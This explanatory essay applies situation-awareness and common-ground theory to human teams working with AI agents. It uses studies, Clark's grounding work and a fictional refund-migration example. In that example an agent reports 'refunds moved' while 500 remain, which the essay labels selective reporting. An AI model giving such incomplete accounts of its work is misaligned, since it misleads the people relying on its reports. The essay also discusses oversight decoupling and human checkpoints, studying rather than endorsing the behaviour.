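# Shared situation awareness and common ground between human teams and AI agents

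## What a team has to know about an AI agent's work

A human–agent team is a group of people who share a job with one or more AI agents, programs that can carry out parts of the work on their own. The agent may write code, analyse data or update customer records while people do the rest, and each side needs information about the other for the parts to fit together. Researchers have studied the same need in human teams for decades. Their two most relevant ideas are situation awareness, a grasp of what is going on that is good enough to act on, and common ground, which is what the members of a group take themselves to know together. Both ideas are older than language models, and how far they apply to an agent depends on how the agent runs and what information it has at any given moment.

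### How an agent runs

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that on its own can only receive text and produce more text. The model becomes an agent when other software gives it tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send a message or change a record. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into three steps (gather context, take action, observe the outcome) and calls the software that runs it the harness.

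An agent might have to move a customer's refund from one payment provider to another. The harness sends the model a text containing the instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request to look up the refund. The harness runs the look-up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model then replies with a second tool call, to create the refund at the new provider, and the harness runs that too. The cycle continues until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and this message is what the user reads. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is the agent's trace.

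The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include everything that should influence the next step. The text a model can use in one call is its context window, which has a maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Information outside the window has no effect on what the agent does next, even if everybody on the team knows it. A larger window helps only up to a point. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills. It attributes this partly to their design, which relates every token to every other, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs of tokens. Pasting the team's whole chat history into the window is therefore a poor way to keep an agent informed.

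Long jobs outgrow the model's context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the software running the model replaces the conversation with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers warn that a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

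Compaction can also make an agent lose track of the order of events. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents did research and wrote it up without human advice. In three of the five runs, just after the software compacted an agent's conversation, the agent treated an old message, to which it had already replied, as if it had just arrived. It therefore pushed back its own deadline, by 260 seconds at most. One of these agents later noticed the extra entry and withdrew it. The delay was trivial, but the same mistake with a payment instruction would be more serious.

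A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the agent keeps only what it or somebody else has stored outside the model. Stored information that later sessions load is called persistent memory, and it often consists of plain text files in which the agent writes notes. (Context files, which an agent loads at the start of every session, do a similar job for standing instructions.) *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows how much can depend on these notes. The researchers wanted a coding agent to run for tens of hours, but after a few hours it grew less active and often fell into idle loops, and compaction did not fix this. They therefore restarted the session every hour, and five minutes before each restart the software prompted the agent to update its memory files.

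An agent that seems to have worked on a job for two days may be a series of sessions, each starting with little more than the previous session's notes. If the notes omit something, the next session won't have it. The missing detail may still be in the trace if the harness saved it, but a person or the agent has to go back and look for it.

### What each side has to keep track of

A team needs to know what an agent has done, is doing and will do next. With an ordinary script, people can learn most of this from the code, because the script follows the same steps each time. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the team cannot tell from the instruction alone which records have changed or where the work stopped. They have to get this from the agent's messages, the trace or the records themselves.

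The agent also needs to know what the team has decided. A human colleague picks up much of this without anyone planning it, by sitting in meetings, overhearing conversations or remembering last week. An agent has only what people or software put into its context window and what it retrieves with its tools. Saying that an agent "knows" about a decision means that the decision is in the window or somewhere the agent will look before it acts. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, likewise use "understands" to describe what an agent stores and does, without making any claim about an inner life.

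A Microsoft Research study by Lindley and colleagues found gaps both in what teams understood of agents' work and in what agents could read of the teams' reasoning. Members of a machine-learning team said that agents increased the volume of code and analyses, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. In a small scientific team, people gathered around a single agent session, debated how to answer its questions, and left with a clearer shared view of the work. But much of that debate, including side decisions and the reasons for them, never entered the prompt, the written specification or anything else the agent could read. The evidence is limited to seven people in one team and four in the other, mostly through interviews and observed sessions, and the researchers present the cases as illustrations rather than tests.

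Their third case, their own working group, suggests that recording everything may not solve the problem. The group stored transcripts of all 186 of its meetings where its agents could reach them. But the agents went first to the files that set out goals and specifications, which often stayed the same while the group's thinking changed, and members found it hard to tell what an agent had in its context at a given moment. A team therefore also has to keep track of what information its agents already have, because a person who wrongly assumes that an agent has a new decision has no reason to pass it on.

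Usage data give some idea of how often people have to supply what an agent lacks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 5% changed the requirements mid-task. The percentages are approximate because Claude classified the interruptions, and they cover only cases in which someone was there to interrupt.

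That condition holds less and less often. In the same data, the median turn, measured from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Agents can work for much longer when the set-up allows it. In the five research runs of *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, they worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 hours before they had a first draft, and the only human actions were to set an access key and open a terminal.

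People also run several agents at the same time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, during one week in June 2026. Among OpenAI staff who used it, 28.6% had five or more agents working at once at some point that week. OpenAI is an unusual workplace, and about two thirds of users in other organisations never had two running together. But a person with five agents cannot watch any of them closely, and each agent may need the same update when the plan changes.

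Agents also usually need human help to finish large research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Even at the October rate, about two in three of these tasks did not succeed without help, and whoever steps in must first find out what the agent has already done.

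### An invented example: 1,200 refunds

In a fictional example, a company is changing its payment provider. Ana, an engineer, tells the team's agent to move all 1,200 refunds that customers are still waiting for from the old provider to the new one. By noon on Tuesday, the agent has moved 700 of them, including 50 for Canadian customers. It has also sent the message "refunds moved" to Ben, who works in customer support, in a private thread. That afternoon, the team meets without the agent and decides that all 200 Canadian refunds must stay with the old provider. When Chloe, from finance, takes over the job on Wednesday, the other 500 refunds are still with the old provider.

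| | Canadian | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Moved by Tuesday noon | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Still with the old provider | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Correct remaining job | return 50, leave 150 | move 350 | |
| What the agent will do if nobody tells it | move 150 | move 350 | move 500 |

The correct job is to move 350 refunds, bring 50 back and leave 150 alone. The new provider should end up with 1,000 refunds and the old one with 200. If nobody tells the agent about the meeting, it will carry out Ana's instruction and move all 500. All 1,200 refunds will then be with the new provider, and the team will have to bring back 200 instead of 50.

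The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers come from different places. The 200 comes from the meeting and the 700 from the agent's work. To get the 50, somebody has to compare the list of refunds the agent has moved with the customers' countries. The countries made no difference to the job on Tuesday morning, so the agent had no reason to note them, and a compaction summary or memory file might well record only "700 moved". Chloe would then have to go back to the trace or to the providers' own records.

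This job shows several failures. The people at the meeting decide that 200 refunds must not be moved, but the agent has already moved 50 of them, so the group's awareness of the agent's work is out of date. Their decision never reaches the agent, so it is missing context. The agent still has Ana's instruction to move everything, which is stale context because the team has replaced it. "Refunds moved" is selective reporting because it omits the 500 that the agent has not moved. Ben can easily take the message to mean all 1,200, and nobody checks how he has understood it, so he and the agent lack common ground. Ana and Chloe cannot see the private thread, so they do not know what Ben may be telling customers. The handoff on Wednesday makes Chloe responsible for the job, though its instruction came from Ana, its progress is in the agent's records and its one exception was decided in a meeting.

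## Situation awareness in individuals and teams

Everyone in the refund example had some correct information, but not enough. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the concept of situation awareness to describe such gaps precisely. Mica Endsley first formally defined the term in 1988, when the main concern was pilots and their displays, and published her full theory in 1995.

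### Perception, comprehension and projection

The U.S. National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's three-level definition of situation awareness. Perception is noticing the things that matter in a situation. Comprehension is understanding what they mean for one's goals. Projection is anticipating their state in the near future.

When Chloe takes over on Wednesday, she opens the new provider's dashboard and sees 700 refunds, which is perception. To reach comprehension, she has to compare the 700 with Tuesday's decision and the customers' countries and conclude that 50 refunds are in the wrong place. Projection is working out that the agent will move another 150 Canadian refunds if it resumes with Ana's instruction.

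A person can fail at any of these levels. Ben read the words "refunds moved" correctly but thought they covered all 1,200, so he failed at comprehension. If Chloe found the 50 misplaced refunds and assumed that the agent would leave the other Canadian ones alone, only her projection would be wrong. To predict correctly what the agent will do, she needs to know which instructions are in its context window. The National Academies therefore say that people need to be aware of what information an AI system has, as well as its current and projected status.

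The levels need not come in order, because projection can direct perception. Someone who expects the agent to resume at nine, for example, will check the queue just before then. Awareness also does not guarantee a good decision. Chloe might understand the whole job and still lack permission to bring the 50 refunds back.

### Team awareness and shared awareness

Endsley defined team situation awareness as the degree to which all members have the situation awareness (SA) that their own responsibilities require. Shared SA is narrower, covering only what more than one member needs to know. Endsley and Jones (2001) defined it as "the degree to which team members possess the same SA on shared SA requirements". Because SA means being right about the situation, two members who make the same mistake do not share SA on that point.

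Suppose Ana and Ben both need five facts on Tuesday evening. Ana has looked up the new provider's count, and Ben has relied on the agent's message.

| Fact that both need | Correct answer | Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Do they agree? | Shared awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds open at the start | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | yes | yes |
| Where Canadian refunds belong | old provider | old provider | old provider | yes | yes |
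| Who takes over on Wednesday | Chloe | Chloe | Chloe | yes | yes |
| Does the agent have the Canadian decision? | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Refunds moved so far | 700 | 700 | 1,200 | no | no |

They agree on four of the five facts but have shared awareness of only three. They will probably discover their disagreement about the number moved the first time they discuss it. Their shared mistake about the agent is harder to discover, because each will confirm the other's belief.

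Team awareness also includes information that only one of them needs, such as the wording of Ben's replies to customers or the expiry date of Ana's access key. If every member had all the awareness their job required, shared awareness would be complete too, since each person's requirements include the common facts. But shared awareness can be complete when team awareness is not. Ana and Ben could both be right about all five common facts while Ana did not know that her key was about to expire.

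A team average would also be misleading. Ana is right on four facts and Ben on three, but Ben is the one who answers customers, and it does not help them that Ana knows the real number. The National Academies similarly say of military teams that it is not enough for some members to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not. They also warn that showing everybody everything overloads people, and recommend displays that fit each role. In their view, how much awareness people need to share with an AI system is still a research question.

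### Freezing the work and asking questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness, starting with a list of what a given role needs to know. Participants work in a simulator, which the experimenter stops at a random moment. The screens go blank, and all participants answer questions at the same time without talking to one another. The experimenter then compares their answers with the actual state of the simulation. An answer counts as right if it falls within a set tolerance, such as ten miles per hour for an aircraft's speed.

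Experimenters draw questions at random from the whole list. If pilots knew they would be asked about fuel at every stop, they would watch the fuel gauge more and something else less, and their awareness would seem to improve when only their attention had shifted.

Stopping the work might itself change how people perform. In a test of this, six experienced former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions they knew the simulator would not stop, in a third they expected a stop that never came, and in a third it stopped for two minutes. Their kills and losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but with six pilots the test could have missed a modest effect.

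For the refund team, the experimenter would pause the agent on Tuesday evening, close the dashboards and ask Ana, Ben and Chloe three questions. The first, how many refunds are with the new provider (700), tests perception. The second, how many of those are in the wrong place (50), tests comprehension. The third, how many the agent will move next if nobody intervenes (500), tests projection. Closing the dashboards seems unfair in an office, however, because Ana does not need to remember the 700 if she can look it up in seconds. Another technique, SPAM, leaves the display in view while people answer, which would suit this kind of work better.

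The evidence that awareness predicts performance is substantial but has weaknesses. The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, in fields including military operations and aviation. Critics reply that the analysis selected positive, statistically significant correlations, so it cannot show how often awareness fails to predict performance and probably exaggerates the size of the link. An older objection is that the concept is circular, because people blame an operator's error on lost awareness and then infer the lost awareness from the error. This objection is fair for many accident reports but weaker against SAGAT, which scores operators' answers separately from the outcome.

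### Expectations about teammates, and losing track of the work

Teams often manage with less communication than their members' different jobs seem to require. The usual explanation is that members share mental models. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, describe mental models as organised representations of tasks, roles, equipment and possible events that guide what people notice and how they interpret it. Training, briefings and joint experience make teammates' models more alike. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas used shared mental models to explain how teams achieve situation awareness, and derived training strategies from this explanation.

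A mental model changes more slowly than awareness, which changes as events unfold. Ana knows that support staff pass news on to customers as soon as they have it, so if she saw the words "refunds moved", she could tell without being asked that Ben needed to hear about the other 500. Ana and Ben's shared mistake in the table comes from a poor model of the agent, which they expect to hear about the Canadian decision as a colleague in the next room would.

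There is little evidence on how shared mental models develop in mixed teams. *I See You* compared teams of three people, two people and an agent, or one person and two agents in simulated emergencies, with either a lot of spatial information or a little. With more spatial information, mental models tended to be more similar in mixed teams and less similar in all-human teams. This interaction was statistically significant, but the follow-up comparisons were inconclusive, so the result is at most a hint that mixed teams depend more on spatial information. Mental models are also difficult to measure objectively, so the National Academies regard the measures of situation awareness as an advantage.

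Good mental models do not make up for missing information, and automation tends to reduce the information people take in. If Ana had moved the refunds by hand, she would have seen the customers' addresses and might have remembered at the meeting that some were Canadian. Because the agent does the work, she sees only a count. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who supervise an automated process lose awareness of it, which makes it harder for them to notice a fault or take over.

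It happens partly because people are poor at watching a process for long periods when little goes wrong, automated systems often fail to display what a supervisor needs, and watching takes less mental effort than doing. All three apply to Ana. Seven hundred successful transfers gave her no reason to look closely, the agent did not mention countries, and she chose none of the steps herself. The National Academies also describe work that runs too fast for anyone to step in before an error occurs. They call the human role in such work "on the loop", meaning that people can still switch the system off or change how it behaves. Ana cannot approve each transfer in time, but she can limit how many the agent makes before it stops.

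### Two rival accounts

Endsley locates situation awareness in individual minds and then considers how closely one person's awareness matches another's. Neville Stanton and colleagues (2006) located it in the whole system of people and the things they use, and called this distributed situation awareness. According to the summary of the theory in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), team members have their own subtasks and so their own views of the situation, which must be compatible but need not be identical. Members pass one another the parts of their views that a teammate can use. These exchanges are called transactive situation awareness.

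The case for this view is strong in large jobs, where nobody can keep track of everything. The provider's records contain the 700, the customer database contains the countries and the meeting notes contain the decision. A team can work well if the right information reaches the right person at the right time, even though no two members have the same picture. The theory already includes objects, so it can also include an agent without anyone having to settle whether the agent has a mind.

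In the refund example, researchers who took this view would map where each piece of information is, who needs it and whether it reached them. The map would have two gaps, because the decision never got from the meeting to the agent, and the countries never got from the customer database into the agent's list of moved refunds. By Tuesday evening, all the necessary information was somewhere in the system and the job was still going wrong, so calling the system "aware" would explain nothing. The transfers are the useful part of the map. This view is also closer to Endsley's than it first appears. Gao and colleagues, comparing the theories, describe shared awareness in hers as having the "same contents", but she requires this only for the facts that members need in common.

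Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and colleagues put the emphasis on interaction. In their theory, interactive team cognition, a team's thinking is something its members do together, so researchers should study it at the level of the team as its members communicate and act. One way is to put an unexpected obstacle in the team's path and record who notices, who tells whom and what the team then does. (Cooke's group has also run such studies with a computer program as one member of a simulated drone crew.)

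The best argument here is that knowledge goes out of date. A team that reliably notices changes and passes them on will recover from the gaps that a freeze would find, whereas a team whose members all know about a problem but expect someone else to mention it will not. In the refund example, the researchers would use the Canadian decision as the obstacle, time how long it took to reach the agent, and check whether the agent's next transfers changed. On Tuesday nobody sends the decision, so the team fails this test whatever its members know. But a record of interactions does not show which information was necessary. If the team exchanged fifty messages about refunds without mentioning a country, somebody would still need a list of requirements like Endsley's to recognise what was missing.

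The rival measures have a practical advantage for teams with agents. The agent's trace, the team's messages and the provider's records already exist, so the team can use them to find a missing transfer or an unsent message without stopping anyone's work. But someone would have to ask Ben to learn that he believes all 1,200 refunds have moved.

### Whether an agent can be aware

Whether an AI agent can have situation awareness depends on the definition. Smith and Hancock (1995) define it as a form of consciousness directed at the outside world, so applying the term to an agent would make a claim about consciousness that no test of teamwork can settle. Endsley's levels allow an operational reading, in which an agent is "aware" of something if it has the information, treats it as significant and acts on a correct forecast. The National Academies take this approach. They use "self-awareness"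 in an AI system to mean only that it tracks its own performance and capabilities, and they note in a footnote that this implies no consciousness.

In this sense, even a thermostat has awareness at the level of perception, because it registers the temperature. Using the word this broadly is fine as long as it helps a team find out what an agent is missing. The levels still make useful distinctions. For example, an agent might have the countries of all 1,200 customers in its context window but never treat them as relevant to the job. It would then have perception without comprehension.

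The freeze method is easier to use on an agent than on a pilot. Software can copy the agent's context window, put a question to the copy and discard the reply without disturbing the original session. The refund agent would probably answer that it has moved 700 refunds, that none is in the wrong place and that it will move 500 more. Its forecast of its own behaviour would be accurate, but it would still be unaware of the team's decision.

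These answers need to be checked against what the agent does next, because the question that prompts them is not part of the job. The question can also point the agent to something it had overlooked. For example, asking "Are any Canadian refunds affected?" may prompt it to look up countries for the first time. Lou and colleagues want more direct evidence, because fluent answers can hide a faulty internal picture of the task. They suggest techniques that examine the model's internal workings, such as maps of which inputs it weighted most. A company that rents a commercial agent usually cannot use these techniques, so most teams must rely on the agent's answers and tool calls.

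Gao and colleagues criticize existing models for treating awareness as something only humans have and machines as objects of that awareness. Their framework gives the person and the AI system the same cycle. A mental model guides action, action explores or changes the world, and what happens in the world updates the mental model. The team has its own cycle, made up of its joint understanding, its joint control of the work and the world they all act on. Information passes between the individual cycles and the team's cycle through the transactive part, a term borrowed from Stanton, which they consider more critical to the team than the individual parts. The person keeps the final decision.

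In the refund example, this exchange fails in both directions because the decision does not reach the agent and news of the 50 misplaced refunds does not reach the people. If the team checked only the people's awareness of the agent, it would find the misplaced refunds but might overlook the missing decision. Checking only the agent's information would produce the opposite result.

The framework is conceptual, and Gao and colleagues report no experiment on it. Their claim that performance will not suffer as long as joint understanding and joint control remain good is close to true by definition. They also suggested in 2023 that an AI system, unlike a person, can treat all information equally. That view now looks outdated, because Anthropic has observed that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills.

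### Does repeated updating bring people and agents into line?

Two-way exchange is useful only if people and agents understand each other better over time. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) were hopeful about this in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, which described continuous feedback loops as keeping shared awareness responsive to change. The same four researchers are doubtful in their 2026 paper. They argue that repeated updating aligns teammates only if the things they track are stable enough, that agents are not stable in this way, and that updating may therefore make people and agents less aligned. The paper is a commentary without new data, and it considers one person working with one agent.

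The argument starts from the claim that, in existing theory, teammates converge by comparing what they expected with what happened and correcting their assumptions. This fairly describes the research on shared mental models, but it fits Endsley's definitions less well, because the degree of shared awareness can fall as easily as it rises. Human teams also do not always converge on the truth. Talking to each other would only make Ana and Ben more confident that the agent has the Canadian decision. Still, the claim is a reasonable description of what tends to happen.

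Lou and colleagues argue that convergence depends on tasks, teammates' behaviour and goals staying within bounds. Yet much of the early research on situation awareness concerned air combat, where very little stays still. People can follow a changing situation if they can see the changes and update their picture quickly enough. The requirement is better stated in those terms, and a team can then check which of the agent's changes are visible and how long people take to notice them.

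They also claim that agents are open-ended in their actions, outputs and objectives. An agent does choose and revise its steps as it works, though it can act only through its tools. Its fluent text can be hard to verify, but this depends on the task. The provider's records show whether 700 refunds have moved, while no such record exists for the quality of a marketing plan. As evidence that objectives change, they cite model updates, new system instructions, wider tool access and stored memories, which can all change how the "same" agent behaves. These changes are real, and a supplier may make some of them without telling the customer. But most happen at identifiable moments, so a team can often log them. In the refund example the problem is the reverse, because the team's objective changes on Tuesday afternoon and the agent's stays the same.

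Lou and colleagues take their boldest step when they move from instability to divergence. They describe several ways in which updating could make things worse. An agent may revise its plan faster than people can follow. Plausible early results may anchor people's judgement and stop them looking for alternatives. An agent may adapt to human responses that its own earlier output has shaped. A correction may also become obsolete when objectives change, which they call corrective obsolescence.

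The speed problem is the best supported of these. An agent that can move 700 refunds by noon will always be ahead of a colleague who checks once a day. The evidence for anchoring comes largely from studies of people receiving advice from algorithms, which is simpler than supervising an agent over hours. The paper reports no experiment in which the feedback between person and agent makes a gap grow, and it leaves the question of when this happens to future research. It is easy to imagine a correction becoming obsolete. If the team told the agent on Tuesday to leave Canadian refunds with the old provider, and the provider closed its Canadian service on Friday, the correction would itself need correcting. But that could happen with a human colleague too. The argument establishes that updating can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

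Lou and colleagues conclude that people and an agent can agree about the state of a task while the people lose control of what the agent does next, which they call oversight decoupling. Ana and the agent agree that 700 refunds have moved, but the next 150 mistakes will follow from an instruction that nobody is looking at. Lou and colleagues propose requiring fresh human permission at set points, such as before an agent exceeds its original scope or commits resources irreversibly. If the refund agent had to stop after every 100 transfers, at most 100 more refunds would move before Ana could intervene. The stop would help only if she then told the agent about the decision, but on Tuesday evening she believes that it already has it. A checkpoint is itself a round of updating, so the proposal assumes that updating works when it is well timed and covers the right things. The argument is therefore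 better read as a case against relying on casual updating than against updating itself.

Lou and colleagues also propose measuring projection congruence, or how far the person and the agent expect the same future and give competing goals the same weight. At Ana's checkpoint, the agent would list 500 transfers as its next steps. The team's list has 350 of those transfers and 50 returns that are not in the agent's plan. Comparing the lists would reveal the 150 unwanted transfers before any went through.

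## Common ground and how people establish it

Two people have shared situation awareness of something when they are both right about it. Before they can act on it together, each must also know that the other knows it. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied this mutual knowledge, which he called common ground. In *Using Language* (1996), he also includes beliefs and assumptions, provided that each person takes the other to hold them too.

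Suppose Ana and Ben each open the agent's log on Tuesday evening, separately, and read that 700 refunds have moved and 500 have not. Both are right, so they have shared awareness of the number. But neither knows that the other has looked, and each thinks the other still believes that all 1,200 have moved. Somebody has to write to the 500 customers who are still waiting. Ana can't just ask Ben to "write to the 500", because as far as she knows he wouldn't understand her, so she writes to them herself. Ben does the same for the same reason, and each customer receives two letters. Either of them could have prevented this by telling the other "I've seen the log, 500 to go", even though the other already knew the number.

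Common ground does not have to be true, so it can also exist without shared awareness. If Ana and Ben mistakenly tell each other that the agent has the Canadian decision, that belief becomes part of their common ground. People can also be wrong about what their common ground is. Clark imagines looking at a shell with his son. Clark thinks they both take it for a snail shell, while his son thinks they both take it for a conch. Neither notices the difference until Clark mentions the snail shell and his son asks which one he means.

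### The regress of mutual knowledge

Ana can rely on Ben having read the log only if she knows he has read it. Even that may not be enough, because if Ben does not know that she knows, he may wait for her to explain before acting. So she also needs to know that he knows that she knows, and the same problem arises at every further level.

The coordinated-attack puzzle shows why sending more messages cannot complete this series. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy army. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. The first general proposes attacking at dawn. He cannot tell whether the proposal arrived, so he will not attack without a reply. The second general replies but cannot tell whether the reply arrived, so he waits for a confirmation, which must itself be confirmed.

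Suppose some plan did work, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or one of them would be alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needed the fewest messages. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no exchange over a channel that may lose messages can turn a new fact into common knowledge.

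Most people manage to meet for dinner without being certain that they have agreed on the plan. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes Don and Michael arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If their connection is unreliable, they may send a few more messages before they treat the plan as settled, and if no answer comes, Don may telephone. They can accept some uncertainty because the worst outcome is a wasted evening.

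Nobody could follow the series "I know that you know that I know" very far. Clark (2025) calculates in *Common Ground* that two people who stopped after four levels would still have 30 separate statements to check, and three people would have 120.

### What people rely on instead

The philosopher David Lewis described a finite alternative in 1969, and Clark adopted it. Two people have common ground about a fact if some event or situation, which Lewis called the basis, meets three conditions: both people know of it, it shows each of them that the other knows of it, and it shows both of them the fact. Tuesday's meeting is a basis for Ana and Ben, since each saw the other there and both heard the decision about Canada. The log is not a basis, because nothing in it shows Ana that Ben has opened it.

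Clark and Marshall argued in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) that people infer common ground from being in the same place, having talked before and belonging to the same community. These inferences also depend on assumptions, such as that the other person was paying attention.

Being together gives people excellent evidence that they both see what is in view, but poor evidence that they share any other knowledge. When Clark and his son look at a shell together, each can be sure that the other sees it, but not that the other knows how old it is. Ana and the agent are never together in this sense. The closest they come is opening the same file, but the agent has only the text as it was when it read the file, even if Ana has changed it since.

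When people talk, they build common ground specific to them and that conversation, so it depends on their remembering the conversation. Clark says that chatbots are limited in this respect because they lack a biography. Persistent memory gives an agent something like a biography, but it is only as complete as the agent's notes.

Strangers in the same community can assume a great deal about each other, often accurately. Clark's 1996 book describes a study in which Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss asked Columbia University students how easily other Columbia students would recognise 15 public figures. The ratings correlated at 0.95 with the actual recognition rates, which ranged from 93% for Woody Allen to zero for the financier T. Boone Pickens. The students were also biased towards their own knowledge. Those who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much more recognisable than the others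 did.

Clark argues that the only community a chatbot shares with its English-speaking users is "English speakers", so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether it can discuss quarks. Models can now discuss more than this suggests, but inferring shared knowledge from community still fails with an agent, for a different reason. If a new colleague in finance talks fluently about refunds, Ana can guess what else that colleague has learned in her career, including how companies tend to treat exceptions. An agent's fluency is much weaker evidence of what it will treat as obvious, and no evidence that it has the company's own rules.

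### How people check each other's understanding

None of this guarantees that a particular remark gets across, so people check as they talk. Clark and his colleagues call this grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah" and she says "no". Only her "no" shows him that she understood the question, so asking it took all four turns.

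A listener may fail to notice a remark, notice it without catching the words, or catch the words without understanding them. Ben thought he had understood "refunds moved", so he saw no reason to ask.

People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming it unless somebody objects. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms of this evidence: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a next turn that fits what came before. A fitting next turn accepts the last remark and continues the conversation at the same time, so it needs no separate confirmation. This is how conversation avoids the generals' problem, which could otherwise arise because the other person might miss an "uh huh" too.

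Grounding stops when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion depends on what they need. Customers who asked British directory enquiries for a telephone number repeated it back more than 70% of the time, because a nearly correct number is useless. Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, rank repeating the content as a higher degree of agreement than just acknowledging it. If Ana told the agent that Canadian refunds must stay with the old provider, she would learn very little from the reply "Understood". If it replied "I'll leave the 150 Canadian refunds where they are", she would know that it is not planning to bring back the other 50.

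Checking that others have understood takes effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that people try to minimise their combined effort rather than each minimising their own. A speaker who cannot find the right word may therefore start anyway and let the listener supply it. The same principle helps to explain repair, the correction of a misunderstanding or mistake. Speakers prefer to notice and correct their own mistakes, because a correction from the listener takes extra turns and the speaker still has to accept it.

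### An experiment with picture cards

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested this view in the laboratory. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from the tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs to match. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then reshuffled both sets and the pair began again, for six rounds in all. The eight pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards.

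One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round it was "the ice skater". The averages changed in the same way:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Placements that took one simple exchange | 18% | 84% |
| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

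Directors also used fewer words towards the end of each round, when fewer cards were left. In the first round, they used an average of 4.6 fewer words from one card to the next, but by the sixth round only 0.4 fewer. If directors had been giving just enough information to pick out one card from those remaining, this saving should have stayed the same across rounds. By the sixth round, a name that both students had accepted worked almost equally well however many cards were left. Practice at describing is unlikely to explain the whole fall in word count, since Krauss and Weinheimer had earlier found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if listeners could talk back.

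The experiment does not prove that directors kept track of what was mutual knowledge, because a director who just reused whatever name had worked last time would produce much the same results. In the card task, each student learned the name "ice skater" and, at the same moment, learned that the other knew it. The psychologist Boaz Keysar argues in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that a proper test has to hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common.

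*Reconsidering Common Ground* (2003) describes an attempt to apply Clark's theory to a recording of an abdominal operation, reports difficulties and recommends that researchers describe joint activity without the terms "grounding" and "common ground". This caution is reasonable for anyone inferring mental states from a recording. But a team can find out who was present when it made a decision, who acknowledged it and who repeated it back without determining what anyone was thinking.

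The card task also shows what a person and an agent lose between sessions. If Ana and the agent have come to call the 500 unmoved refunds "the stragglers", the agent won't know that name in the next session unless someone has stored it. If no one has, Ana will need to describe the refunds in full again, as partners do in the first round of the task, and she may not realise it.

### Eight constraints in a chat with an agent

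How people ground a remark depends on the medium they use. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may or may not have, which they call constraints. Face-to-face conversation has the first six in the table below, and email has only the last two. The right-hand column applies the list to typed chat with an agent.

| Constraint | Meaning | In typed chat with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same physical surroundings | Absent, even when both have opened the same file |
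| Visibility | Each can see the other | Absent. The person may see a list of the agent's actions, but the agent cannot see a puzzled face or an empty chair |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Absent |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives roughly when the sender produces it | Present while the agent is idle. During a job, a message may have to wait for a later call to the model |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Only seems present. The person can type while a reply appears, but the typing does not affect that reply |
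| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Present on the screen, but compaction can make the agent lose track of the order |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back to earlier messages | Present for the person. The agent can use only what is in its context window or what it retrieves |
| Revisability | The sender can revise a message before sending it | Present for the person. The agent's text often appears as the model generates it, unless the agent drafts it first |

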